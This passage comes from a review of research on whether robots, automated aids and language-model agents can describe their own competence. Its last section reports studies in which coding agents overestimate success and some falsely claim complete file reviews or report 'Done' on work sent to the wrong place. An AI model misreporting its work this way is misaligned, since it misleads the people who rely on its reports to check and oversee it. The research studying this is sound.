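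Average trust is also a poor test of accurate reports, because they should raise trust on some tasks and lower it on others, and the two effects could cancel out. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may also have been the wrong one. They had assumed that people would rate the robot's self-assessment along with its driving, but participants may have considered only the driving. Someone might reasonably distrust a robot's driving but trust its warnings that it is about to drive badly.

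Later descriptions of the experiment make stronger claims about trust. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports "increased trust" in its abstract. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, describes participants' trust as calibrated with the robot's capabilities. People did trust good robots more than erratic ones, but the test that shows this combined tasks with and without reports. Crediting the reports would require showing that this difference was larger when people had informed reports, and the first paper doesn't test that. It has much stronger evidence that people changed how they used the robot than that they changed how they felt about it.

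### Reports from a real robot

When a robot fails in either online experiment, participants lose only a few points and no equipment is damaged. Conlon has also run an experiment in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot that forecast its competence before a task and updated the forecast during it. According to its project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, the experiment was meant to test whether such a robot helps people divide their attention between the robot and other work. This is closer to an operator's real problem than either online experiment, because watching the robot takes time from other work.

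The project page gives no results. Israelsen and colleagues mention a study with a physical robot that people could watch succeed or fail, and say its findings were similar to those of the truck study. This may be the experiment on the project page, but they give no figures for it.

Even with full results, 21 people would be too few to detect small effects. If each person worked both with and without updates, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but the effect of informed reports on capability ratings in the grid experiment was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment could still detect a large effect on how people divided their time.

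*Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024) describes a separate field project at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where scientists live for weeks as if they were on Mars and wear spacesuits to go outside. A crew of six used a four-wheeled robot to film the surroundings. Before each task, the robot assessed whether it could reach the place, avoid obstacles and return before its battery ran out.

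The station is a good example of where operators need such reports. Messages to Mars take many minutes each way, so the crew couldn't phone the engineers. When the commander, Pawel Sawicki, had trouble with the robot, he had to email Conlon in Colorado and wait for an answer. A crew in this position can use only its own knowledge and the robot's reports to decide whether to send the robot.

After some early technical problems, the robot completed every survey the crew asked for. This makes the mission a weak test of the robot's reports, because it couldn't show whether they would have warned of a failure. The university also doesn't mention any comparison with a robot that gave no reports. Sawicki said one of the key lessons was how to make the system robust enough for people in spacesuits to use outdoors. He and Conlon later published a paper on the robot's use at the station (Conlon, Sawicki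 and colleagues (2025), in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*).

Other recent work from the group has focused on the forecasts themselves. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* combines experiments on the reassessment method with a demonstration that included a person. A demonstration can show that someone is able to use the updates, but not that she decides better with them. In their 2025 aircraft study, Conlon and colleagues discuss how to present the forecasts to human partners, but their results concern how much computation the forecasts require and how well the calculations perform.

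### Would more detail help?

Both online experiments used very short reports, so they don't show whether operators would benefit from more detail. McGinley and Ahmed proposed a study to test this, using a simulated rover that has to collect rock samples on the Moon. Participants would decide whether to send the rover, as in the truck study, but it would face craters and boulders instead of a gang. There is no clear sign that anyone has run the study.

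In the prototype, users could open a rating to see what was behind it. A graph showed the total rewards the rover might earn, with several possible competency standards marked on it, so users could see how the rover's confidence changed with a higher or lower standard. They could also view routes on a map, linked to points on the graph, to see what kind of trip led to a poor result.

McGinley and Ahmed expected the extra detail to protect trust after a failure. Suppose the rover reports low confidence and then gets stuck. A user who saw only the rating might conclude the rover is useless, while one who had looked at the map would know it had to pass between several craters. They also expected users to score higher because they would understand the rover's limits better. They planned to record which parts of the screen people opened to see whether anyone used the detail.

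The map seems more promising than the graph. It shows where the trouble is, which could help an operator choose another destination or take over for part of the route. The graph uses reward points, which mean little to most operators. But participants in the proposed study could only send the rover or keep it back, so they couldn't act on much of what the map showed. The map might be more useful in a task like Conlon's, where people could take over near a crater.

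### Limits of the experiments

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton et al., 2022) divides the exchange between a robot and a person into four stages. The robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person forms an understanding of the robot's ability, and the robot interprets the person's intentions, values and assessments. The two online experiments varied what the robot communicated and measured people's decisions and trust. The published accounts don't cover what participants understood from the reports, so those who decided badly may have misread the reports or understood them and still chosen poorly.

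In the grid experiment, the software that forecast the robot's runs used the same rules and layout as the task itself, so at least for the good robots, the forecasts had no errors from a wrong model of the world. Forecasts for a real robot could easily have such errors, and there is little reason to expect operators to notice them quickly, since participants tended to follow both random and informed reports. The benefit measured online is probably closer to the most a short report can offer than to what an operator would get from a real robot.

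The participants were Mechanical Turk workers with a few minutes of training and no other responsibilities. A professional operator might gain less from a report than they did because she already knows which jobs the robot does badly, or more because she has learned what each label means in practice.

All of this work comes from Nisar Ahmed's laboratory at Colorado and its collaborators, who also developed the method for calculating the reports. That is normal for a new method, but another group might choose different scoring rules, labels or map difficulty, which can affect how useful a report appears. For example, if nearly every map were easy, participants could do well by always sending the truck, and even a perfect forecast would hardly improve their scores.

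The reports in both experiments were also much simpler than a full competency statement. Participants read one or two verbal ratings, without a percentage, a list of conditions or a record of past trials. The results are evidence that a brief warning can help people decide when to use a simulated robot. They don't show whether the dispatcher in the medicine example would decide better after reading that the drone's forecast is based on 100 rainy trips and doesn't apply in winds above 20 km/h.

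## What do experiments with other automated aids show about trust?

The two online experiments with simulated robots came from one laboratory, used reports a few words long and found little change in trust. Researchers in aviation, driving and decision support have tested similar information on trained pilots, drivers in simulators, and people who judged individual cases with a computer's advice. In most of these studies, the machine displayed its confidence level or how often it was right.

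These results only partly apply to competency statements. An icing aid or a program that predicts incomes gives advice on one case, and the person using it can usually look at the evidence herself and makes the final decision soon afterwards. A dispatcher hands over a whole task, often before it begins, without being able to see what the truck will meet on the road, and may not be able to step in later. The studies are most useful for questions that these differences hardly affect, such as whether people respond to changes in the displayed confidence and how much attention the display takes from other work.

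Another difficulty is that studies use the word "confidence" for different things, as Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) found in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, a survey of research on when people should accept a machine's advice. In one study with pilots, it meant how closely the present situation matched the program's training data. In another, it meant how often the program had been right in similar cases. The two can differ, since a program may have been trained on thousands of cases like the present one and still get half of them wrong.

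### How to measure calibrated trust

Average trust is a poor measure of calibration. Researchers can instead repeat a short question as conditions change, or ask people how often they think the system succeeds and compare their estimate with its actual success rate. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Khavas and Robinette, 2021) defines over-trust as an estimate above the actual rate and under-trust as an estimate below it.

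The table applies this to the parking assistant that succeeds in 95 percent of wide bays and 45 percent of tight ones. The drivers' estimates are invented. The last column shows how far they are, on average, from the actual rates.

| What the driver sees | Estimate for wide bays | Estimate for tight bays | Average trust | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 60% | 70% | 15 points |
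| "This assistant is highly reliable" | 95% | 85% | 90% | 20 points |
| A forecast for each bay | 90% | 50% | 70% | 5 points |

The general assurance raises average trust by 20 points but worsens calibration, because it leads the driver to expect the assistant to manage tight bays. The forecasts greatly improve calibration without changing average trust. In an experiment that measured only average trust, the assurance would look better and the forecasts would appear to have no effect.

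Trust is also only useful if it leads people to rely on the system at the right times. For tasks with two possible answers, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, measure this with two ratios:

over-reliance = wrong final decisions after wrong advice / all cases of wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong final decisions after right advice / all cases of right advice

Suppose an aid gives 20 pieces of advice, of which 15 are right. If a person accepts four of the five wrong ones, her over-reliance is 80 percent, and if she rejects three of the 15 right ones, her under-reliance is 20 percent. Both errors can be serious. Cancro and colleagues describe how operators' trust in a Patriot missile system's wrong course of action led to the shooting down of a Royal Air Force jet. They also cite an estimate that judges who followed a program's advice could have detained about 42 percent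 fewer people before trial with no increase in crime.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios can count a person's own mistakes as over-reliance. Someone who ignores the aid completely will still make mistakes, and some of these may match the aid's wrong advice. A stricter measure is how often a person's final answer was right in cases where her first answer differed from the aid's.

### Pilots with an icing aid

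*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes the experiment closest to real operation. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using a neural-network program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the program was overall, and half also saw a display of its confidence that was updated throughout the flight.

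Pilots who saw the program's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the program's accuracy more precisely.

The comparison is useful for competency statements because the pilots without updates were like a dispatcher who knows only that a drone succeeds on 94 percent of its trips. Both groups had an overall figure, so the benefit came from learning how the program was doing at the time. The displayed confidence was based on how well the situation matched the program's training data, so pilots could evidently make good use of a measure that wasn't a probability of success. However, each group had only 15 pilots, all of them instructors with the skill to fly the aircraft well when they rejected the advice.

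*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier experiment with an icing aid, in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with a display of the aircraft's status, or with a display that recommended an action. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display recommended an action. This is a reason for caution about statements that recommend manual override, because a mistaken recommendation gives the operator the wrong response, whereas she would still have to work one out from a mistaken forecast.

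Pilots may also be unwilling to weigh a system's confidence in a crisis. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* describes an unfinished study in which pilots tried two prototypes for choosing where to divert a flight. They refused to judge in the middle of an emergency how far to trust the system, and demanded that it be trustworthy from the start. They seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints about information they should notice to a ranked list of options. This feedback is preliminary, and what pilots want may differ from what helps them, but it suggests that operators should learn what a system can do before they need it in an emergency.

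### Drivers who can see the car's uncertainty

Driving studies have tested the same idea on people with much less training. In a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, an automated car showed its uncertainty as a row of seven bars on the instrument panel. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the display spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers without it, but took control faster when they had to.

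The faster takeovers suggest that the drivers looked away from the road when the car was coping well. If so, the extra time they spent looking away is what good calibration should produce. Someone who measured only how long they watched the road would have concluded that they relied on the car too much.

In their own experiment, Kunze and colleagues examined more closely when drivers paid attention. Their 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 meters to about 90. In half of the experimental conditions, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. In the thickest fog, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, the car signaled the driver to take over.

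| Measure | With heartbeat display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Fell as fog thickened | Did not follow the fog |
| Closest approach to a collision | 2.8 seconds away | 1.6 seconds away |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Drivers with the display didn't react significantly faster, but all the other differences were statistically significant. They swerved less sharply and left more room, probably because they already knew what was around them. They had also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the drive. When the heartbeat was at its highest, they cut the share of time they spent looking at the tablet by 22 percentage points.

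The drivers without a display could see the fog too, but their trust didn't vary with it. They may have been too busy with the tablet, or may not have realized that fog affects a car's sensors. Either way, the display gave drivers information that they didn't get from looking out of the window.

Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display helped drivers calibrate their trust, but the results show only that trust moved in the right direction. The car failed once, in the thickest fog, so we don't know how often it would have failed at each level of visibility or how much trust would have been appropriate. Every participant also experienced the fog levels in the same order. Measuring calibration fully would require a known failure rate for each condition, as in the parking table.

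### Better-calibrated reliance without better decisions

People can rely on a system more when it is more likely to be right and still not make better decisions. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, participants predicted people's incomes with advice from a program that could show how many times out of 10 it was right in similar cases. According to a review of this and similar work by Ma and colleagues, participants relied on the program more when it showed higher confidence, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

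Ma and colleagues' first experiment helps to explain how this can happen. It used the same kind of task, in which participants read a short profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The program was right on 9 of the 10 cases where it had high confidence and 6 of the 10 where it had low confidence, so someone who always followed it would get 15 of 20 right.

Now suppose she follows it only when its confidence is high and uses her own judgment on the other 10 cases. Her total depends on how good that judgment is:

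| Her own accuracy on the low-confidence cases | Total right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 |
| 60% | 15 |
| 80% | 17 |

The pattern of her reliance is sensible in all three rows, but it helps only in the last one. Cases that are hard for the program may well be hard for her too, since both work from the same profile. She can use the displayed confidence to judge when to doubt the program, but not to find a better answer.

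In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 50 people saw the program's confidence and 44 didn't, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Those who saw it had lower over-reliance but higher under-reliance. The researchers suggest that the confidence scores reminded people that the advice was uncertain, so they followed it less in general.

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots may have done better because they could feel how the aircraft responded and try another maneuver. Competency statements are likely to be most useful to operators who also have another option. For example, a warning about a drone helps a dispatcher much more if she can send a car instead, even if she knows nothing about drones.

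### Operators have to know their own competence

An operator deciding whether to take over from a machine needs to know her own success rate as well as the machine's. Suppose a drone's competency statement correctly gives it a 60 percent chance of landing safely in gusty wind. An operator should take over if she could land it by hand 80 percent of the time, but not if she could do so only 40 percent of the time. A beginner who succeeds 40 percent of the time but believes she succeeds 80 percent of the time will wrongly take over, even if she understands the statement.

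Ma and colleagues tested whether people can learn to judge their own accuracy better. They used the expected calibration error to measure how far people's confidence was from their accuracy. To calculate it, they grouped each person's predictions by confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. For example, if someone is 90 percent sure of ten predictions and gets seven right, and 60 percent sure of another ten and gets six right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 10 points.

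People with larger self-assessment errors had higher over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and higher under-reliance (0.40). This fits the idea that misjudging oneself leads to bad reliance, but low skill at the task may explain some of the correlation. People who are poor at the task make more wrong decisions whatever the advice, which raises both ratios, and they may also be more overconfident.

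In a second experiment, 241 people made predictions without a program's advice. Some had to think of reasons why they might be wrong, some could bet on their answers, and some first had a practice session that showed them the right answers and how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. A fourth group had no help. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both made self-confidence more accurate, but betting didn't. The group with no help had the least accurate self-confidence, yet they rated it as more appropriate than the reasons and feedback groups rated theirs. Operators who need this kind of help may therefore be unlikely to ask for it.

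In the third experiment, all 117 participants saw the program's advice and its confidence, and 57 of them had the feedback session first. When these 57 disagreed with the program, they went with the more confident answer more often than the other 60 did. Their under-reliance was lower, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower. Their final accuracy was also higher, and only they did better than the program would have done alone.

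The result is promising, but it doesn't show that knowing their own ability helped participants. The feedback group had practiced on 20 extra cases with the answers, while the others had only a few demonstrations, so much of the benefit could have come from getting better at predicting incomes. Before seeing any advice, the feedback group was already right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the program, and the advice didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. On the stricter measure, which counts only cases where the person and the program first disagreed, the groups didn't differ significantly. An experiment could separate the effect of practice from that of self-knowledge by giving everyone the same practice and answers, and showing only half of them how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

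Feedback gave people better self-knowledge, but when the program was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, those who had received it made more errors than those who hadn't, because they were more inclined to follow whichever party was more confident. Ma and colleagues advise designers to check that the system's confidence is calibrated before they calibrate the user's.

For a drone or a car, designers could adapt the feedback session by having operators fly or drive a simulator by hand in several kinds of weather and recording the results. The competency statement could then show the operator's success rate next to the machine's. Each operator would need many trials, for the same reason a machine does, and might resent or dispute the figure. In earlier work by Ma's group, some users doubted a system's estimate of their own chance of being right.

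### Do the displays add too much work?

A display that operators must keep checking takes attention from the work it is supposed to support. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, drivers spent about 12 percent of their time before the takeover looking at the heartbeat display. Even in clear weather, they completed fewer searches on the tablet than drivers without the display. They also reported more effort and disliked having to watch the display for changes. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other items of the workload questionnaire, such as mental demand and frustration.

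More detailed information can increase people's workload without helping them do the task better. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) had 45 people direct drones in a fishing game that imitated the work of a naval patrol aircraft's crew. When a drone couldn't drop its line, it reported only that there was an error, the type of error, or both the type and the cause, depending on the group. People who received the most detail had a significantly higher workload than those who received the least, but they didn't catch more of the right fish or answer questions about the situation more accurately.

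The drones spoke their reports aloud, however, and Bond and colleagues think participants became overwhelmed because they had to wait for long messages to finish before they could give a command. The same details on a screen might have caused less trouble. The experiment also had only about 15 people in each group, so it was likely to detect a difference in performance only if the difference was very large, about one standard deviation. And the reports explained what had just gone wrong rather than forecasting how a task would go.

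The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, however, recommends showing operators the reasoning of autonomous systems. It tested displays that did this for a collision-avoidance system and found that they affected people's awareness of the situation and their performance but not their mental workload. Helldin's drivers, who had only seven bars to read, had more time for other tasks with the display than without it.

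Extra work therefore seems to depend much more on how a display delivers information than on whether the operator gets any. Reading a statement before the task takes her half a minute, once. A display that she has to keep watching takes her attention throughout the task, so an alert when the forecast crosses her standard would probably be better. Kunze and colleagues added a red flash when the heartbeat rose, but drivers still felt that they had to keep looking. The researchers recommend displays that people can notice out of the corner of the eye.

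### Does experience outweigh the statement?

An operator who uses a system every day will form her own opinion of it and may stop paying attention to what it reports. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this in large randomized experiments with non-specialists. They varied a program's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy people observed while using it. They measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their predictions to match the program's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on what people had observed.

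When results are obvious, people can quickly come to rely on their experience with an automated aid rather than on what it says about itself. Perkins and colleagues ran an online search-and-rescue game in which people decided after each of ten rounds whether to accept a robot's findings, then saw its score. One robot gained points in every round but warned after the third that it would do badly in the next. The number of people who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another robot lost points in every round but apologized and promised to improve, and acceptances rose from 10 to 18. People ignored the messages after about two rounds, apparently because they had learned that the messages didn't predict the robots' scores. The groups were small and the results are preliminary.

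Ignoring a false statement is good judgment, so these results aren't an argument against accurate statements. It is harder to decide how much weight an operator should give to a few results of her own. Suppose a drone's statement gives a 90 percent success rate, but she sees it succeed on only 6 of 10 trips. If the statement is based on 1,000 trips in the same conditions, adding hers gives 906 successes in 1,010 trips, which is still about 90 percent. If it is based on 10 trips, the combined rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. She can make this adjustment only if the statement includes the number of trips it is based on.

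She also has a reason to doubt that conditions are the same. A drone with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed on 6 or fewer trips in only about one of every 80 batches of 10. Her experience may be the first sign of a change the statement doesn't cover, such as a worn motor. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) similarly argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information.

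Experience is a much poorer guide to rare failures. An operator who watches a system with a 99 percent success rate do 28 tasks has about a 75 percent chance of seeing no failure, in which case she can't tell it from a system that never fails. Experience also can't guide her in conditions she hasn't met. In two of the experiments, displayed information added something that experience hadn't supplied. McGuirl and Sarter's two groups of pilots flew the same number of approaches, but those who saw the program's confidence change ended up with more precise estimates of its accuracy. In fog, the heartbeat display lowered drivers' trust in the car before it had failed on the motorway.

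### Does any assurance raise trust, whatever it contains?

People might respond to the presence of a confident report and not to its contents. Among the studies of aids, the best test of this is Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, a detection aid reported 25, 50 or 75 percent confidence that the image contained an enemy target, and the student decided whether it did. The confidence figures matched how often the images in each group contained a target. In half of the design, Spain and Bliss described the aid as an advanced expert system with superior test scores, and in the other half they described it as obsolete.

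When the images were poor, students followed the "expert" aid more than the "obsolete" one. At 50 percent confidence, they reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images with the "expert" aid and 12.8 with the "obsolete" one. At 75 percent, the figures were 20.3 and 17.8. The two aids gave identical information, so the difference came from the description alone. When the images were clear, the description made no significant difference. An operator is probably most open to this influence when she can't check the system's work, which is also when she most needs an accurate statement.

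However, the contents mattered much more than the description. With clear images, students reported a target in about 18 of 24 images when the aid's confidence was 75 percent, about 13 at 50 percent and about 8 at 25 percent. A drawback, according to Spain and Bliss, is that students also reported more targets that weren't there when the aid's confidence was higher. With poor images, they reported a target in 81 percent of the empty images at 75 percent confidence, compared with 57 percent when they had no aid.

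This increase isn't necessarily a mistake. A student who couldn't make out anything in an image would be right most often by reporting a target every time the aid was 75 percent confident. Out of 24 such images, she would be right on the 18 that contained a target and wrong on the six that were empty. Whether that is a good policy depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed target, and neither the aid's confidence nor the student's trust measures that.

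Other studies suggest that reports don't always raise trust. In clear weather, drivers with the heartbeat display didn't trust the car significantly more than other drivers did, and their trust fell as the fog thickened. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, showing people the program's confidence seems to have made them rely on the program less. In Perkins and colleagues' study, the pessimistic robot's partners lost trust in it even though it was doing well.

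The content of a report therefore affects people, and whether this helps or harms them depends on the report's accuracy. The students' response to the word "expert" and the game players' response to an apology fit the results of the robot experiment in which people followed random labels. Explanations can have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues cite several studies in which a program's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, perhaps because people took the fact that there was an explanation as a sign of quality, without examining its content.

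A designer can check whether a competency statement's contents affect trust by comparing it with one that has the same layout and tone but uninformative contents. The published tests of the robot experiment did not include this comparison. If operators trust the system just as much with the real statement as with the uninformative one on tasks where the system is likely to fail, the real statement's contents are not helping them decide when to trust it.

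## Can language-model agents describe their own competence?

A language-model agent can write a convincing competency statement without assessing anything. When the simulated robot on the grid reported "good confidence", the label came from 100 simulated runs, and an engineer could check the simulation. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and "I can do this" is a likely reply to a request for help. The sentence may reflect something the model has learned about where it succeeds, or it may only resemble what people write in that situation. A reader can't tell which from the wording, and researchers can find out only by comparing many such statements with the model's results.

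An agent of this kind works through a task in many steps, using tools that search files or run code, for example. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The agent can make three kinds of statement about its work:

- **Confidence in an answer** covers a single output. The agent might be 90 percent sure that the fault is in the checkout file.
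- **A forecast of success** covers the whole task and comes before the work starts. The agent might give a 70 percent chance that its repair will pass the shop's tests.
- **A report of success** comes afterwards, such as "I have fixed the fault and all the tests pass."

The forecast is closest to a competency statement, because the developer can still give the job to a colleague. When she reads the report, she has to decide how carefully to check the work.

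### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate sessions. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

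Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models tended to improve as they became more capable.

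*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 harder tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could read the code but not run or change it, and again afterwards, when it could also see the proposed repair.

| Agent | Actual success | Forecast before | Estimate after | Estimate after a search for bugs |
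|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures only weakly, with scores of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Using each agent's average success rate as the forecast for every task would have been more accurate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.33, while a constant forecast of 35 percent would have scored 0.23 (lower is better). The gap was larger for the other two agents.

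Engineers can correct estimates that are consistently too high by rescaling them. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of finished work, the average gap between estimated and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it doesn't help a developer choose which jobs to hand over.

Some newer models make the opposite error, at least on a related task. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed research experiments and predicted whether a particular result would occur. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. This is only indirect evidence about competency forecasts, because the agents were predicting experimental results rather than whether they could do a job.

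Agents' optimism about success doesn't extend to their speed. In *AgentTime* (2026), three agents forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks. All three overestimated, by a factor of about 1.3 for Claude Fable 5.1, 1.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

### Do forecasts improve during the task?

An agent that has read the code and tried a fix has much more information than one that has read only the request. Barkan and colleagues therefore expected forecasts to improve during a task. They gave ten models 499 programming tasks, allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a new forecast after each call.

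The results mostly contradicted them. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. Four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the first step. The Sonnet models' forecasts rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on the others, so the forecasts were most informative early on, before those for the failures caught up. Models that could reason before replying did no better than the rest.

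Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell during a task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, while its actual success rate was 27 percent. The estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so a developer who stopped every run with a low estimate would have stopped successful and failed runs at almost the same rate.

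The two studies may disagree because of who made the estimates. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work made them. Kaddour and colleagues used a second copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion in an unfinished run, which could make any run look doubtful. Their tasks were also harder. Running both methods on the same tasks would show which difference matters.

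Measures other than the agent's own words seem to have a similar problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined established uncertainty measures in agents that research a question over many steps, and concluded that the early values of these measures can't predict failure.

### Learning from failure

Agents might do better if they could see their own record. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a short program. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the program worked and cost $1 if it didn't. The model could see all its earlier contracts and results, and Barkan and colleagues warned it that a failure after accepting was a sign of overconfidence.

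The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and earned about nothing throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do, but its profits could rise anyway, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It forecasts a 90 percent chance of success on tasks where its real chance is 70 percent, and 80 percent on tasks where its real chance is 30 percent. If it accepts both kinds equally often, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 90 percent tasks, it earns an average of 40 cents on each. Its forecasts are still too high, but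 it now uses the difference between them to choose which tasks to accept.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions largely fitted their stated forecasts. This is evidence that the forecasts informed the decisions, so better forecasts should lead to better decisions about which jobs to accept. However, the models in this experiment received clear and immediate feedback on every program. The developer may not find out for weeks that the shop still charges some customers twice, and the agent can't learn from the failure until someone reports it to the agent.

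### Reports after the work

Kaddour and colleagues found that models predicted success no better after seeing a finished repair than before work began, although finished work should be easier to judge. For all three models, the later estimates separated successes from failures slightly less well than the earlier ones, though the differences weren't statistically significant. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model gave a 45 percent chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name of the setting. After seeing a repair that looked plausible but failed, the model gave 82 percent.

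The most recent evidence covers much longer tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on some cases, but the final score came from cases they hadn't seen. After each run, the same model read the log and predicted the final score on a scale from 0 to 100.

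All 14 models predicted scores that were too high, by an average of 21 points. The error ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the score 80 percent of the time but contained it only 55 percent of the time.

Most of the error arose because the models did not allow for new conditions. The agents' work scored 18 points lower on the unseen cases than on the ones they could test, but the models predicted a drop of only 5.5 points. On two tasks that required software to work on new machines or in new regions, the models predicted average scores of 75 to 82, but the actual averages were 24 to 33.

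In half of the runs, the agent had named the risk that its work wouldn't carry over to new cases, yet the predictions for those runs were just as far off. People who read a competency statement written by a language model therefore can't assume that its forecast accounts for a risk just because the statement correctly names it.

The predictions were still somewhat useful for choosing between attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the one with the highest prediction from eight attempts, they got 41 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. Picking by the score on the cases the agents could test got slightly more of that improvement, 50 percent.

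An agent's report can also misstate what the agent did, which is easier to check than whether the work is good. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review every file in a set, then compared their reports with records of the files they had opened. A file counted as reviewed if even one line had reached the agent. The agent missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of these incomplete runs, it claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27 percent it didn't mention the gap.

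Models misreported incomplete reviews in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59 percent of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made false claims in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 66 percent. Agents that made false claims missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

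Even a report with accurate details can give the wrong impression. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had uploaded them to a different place from the one the request was tracking, so the person who asked for the changes didn't get them.

How often an agent's claims of success are true is a poor measure of how informative they are. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer, on the same 361 tasks:

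| | Qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Claims of completion that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Times it reported failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims to have finished a task were true much more often, but only because it solved more tasks. A user would learn almost nothing from such a claim, since the agent's chance of having succeeded was 80 percent with or without it. The same claim raised the chance from 31 to 45 percent for the weaker agent, which also reported many of its failures.

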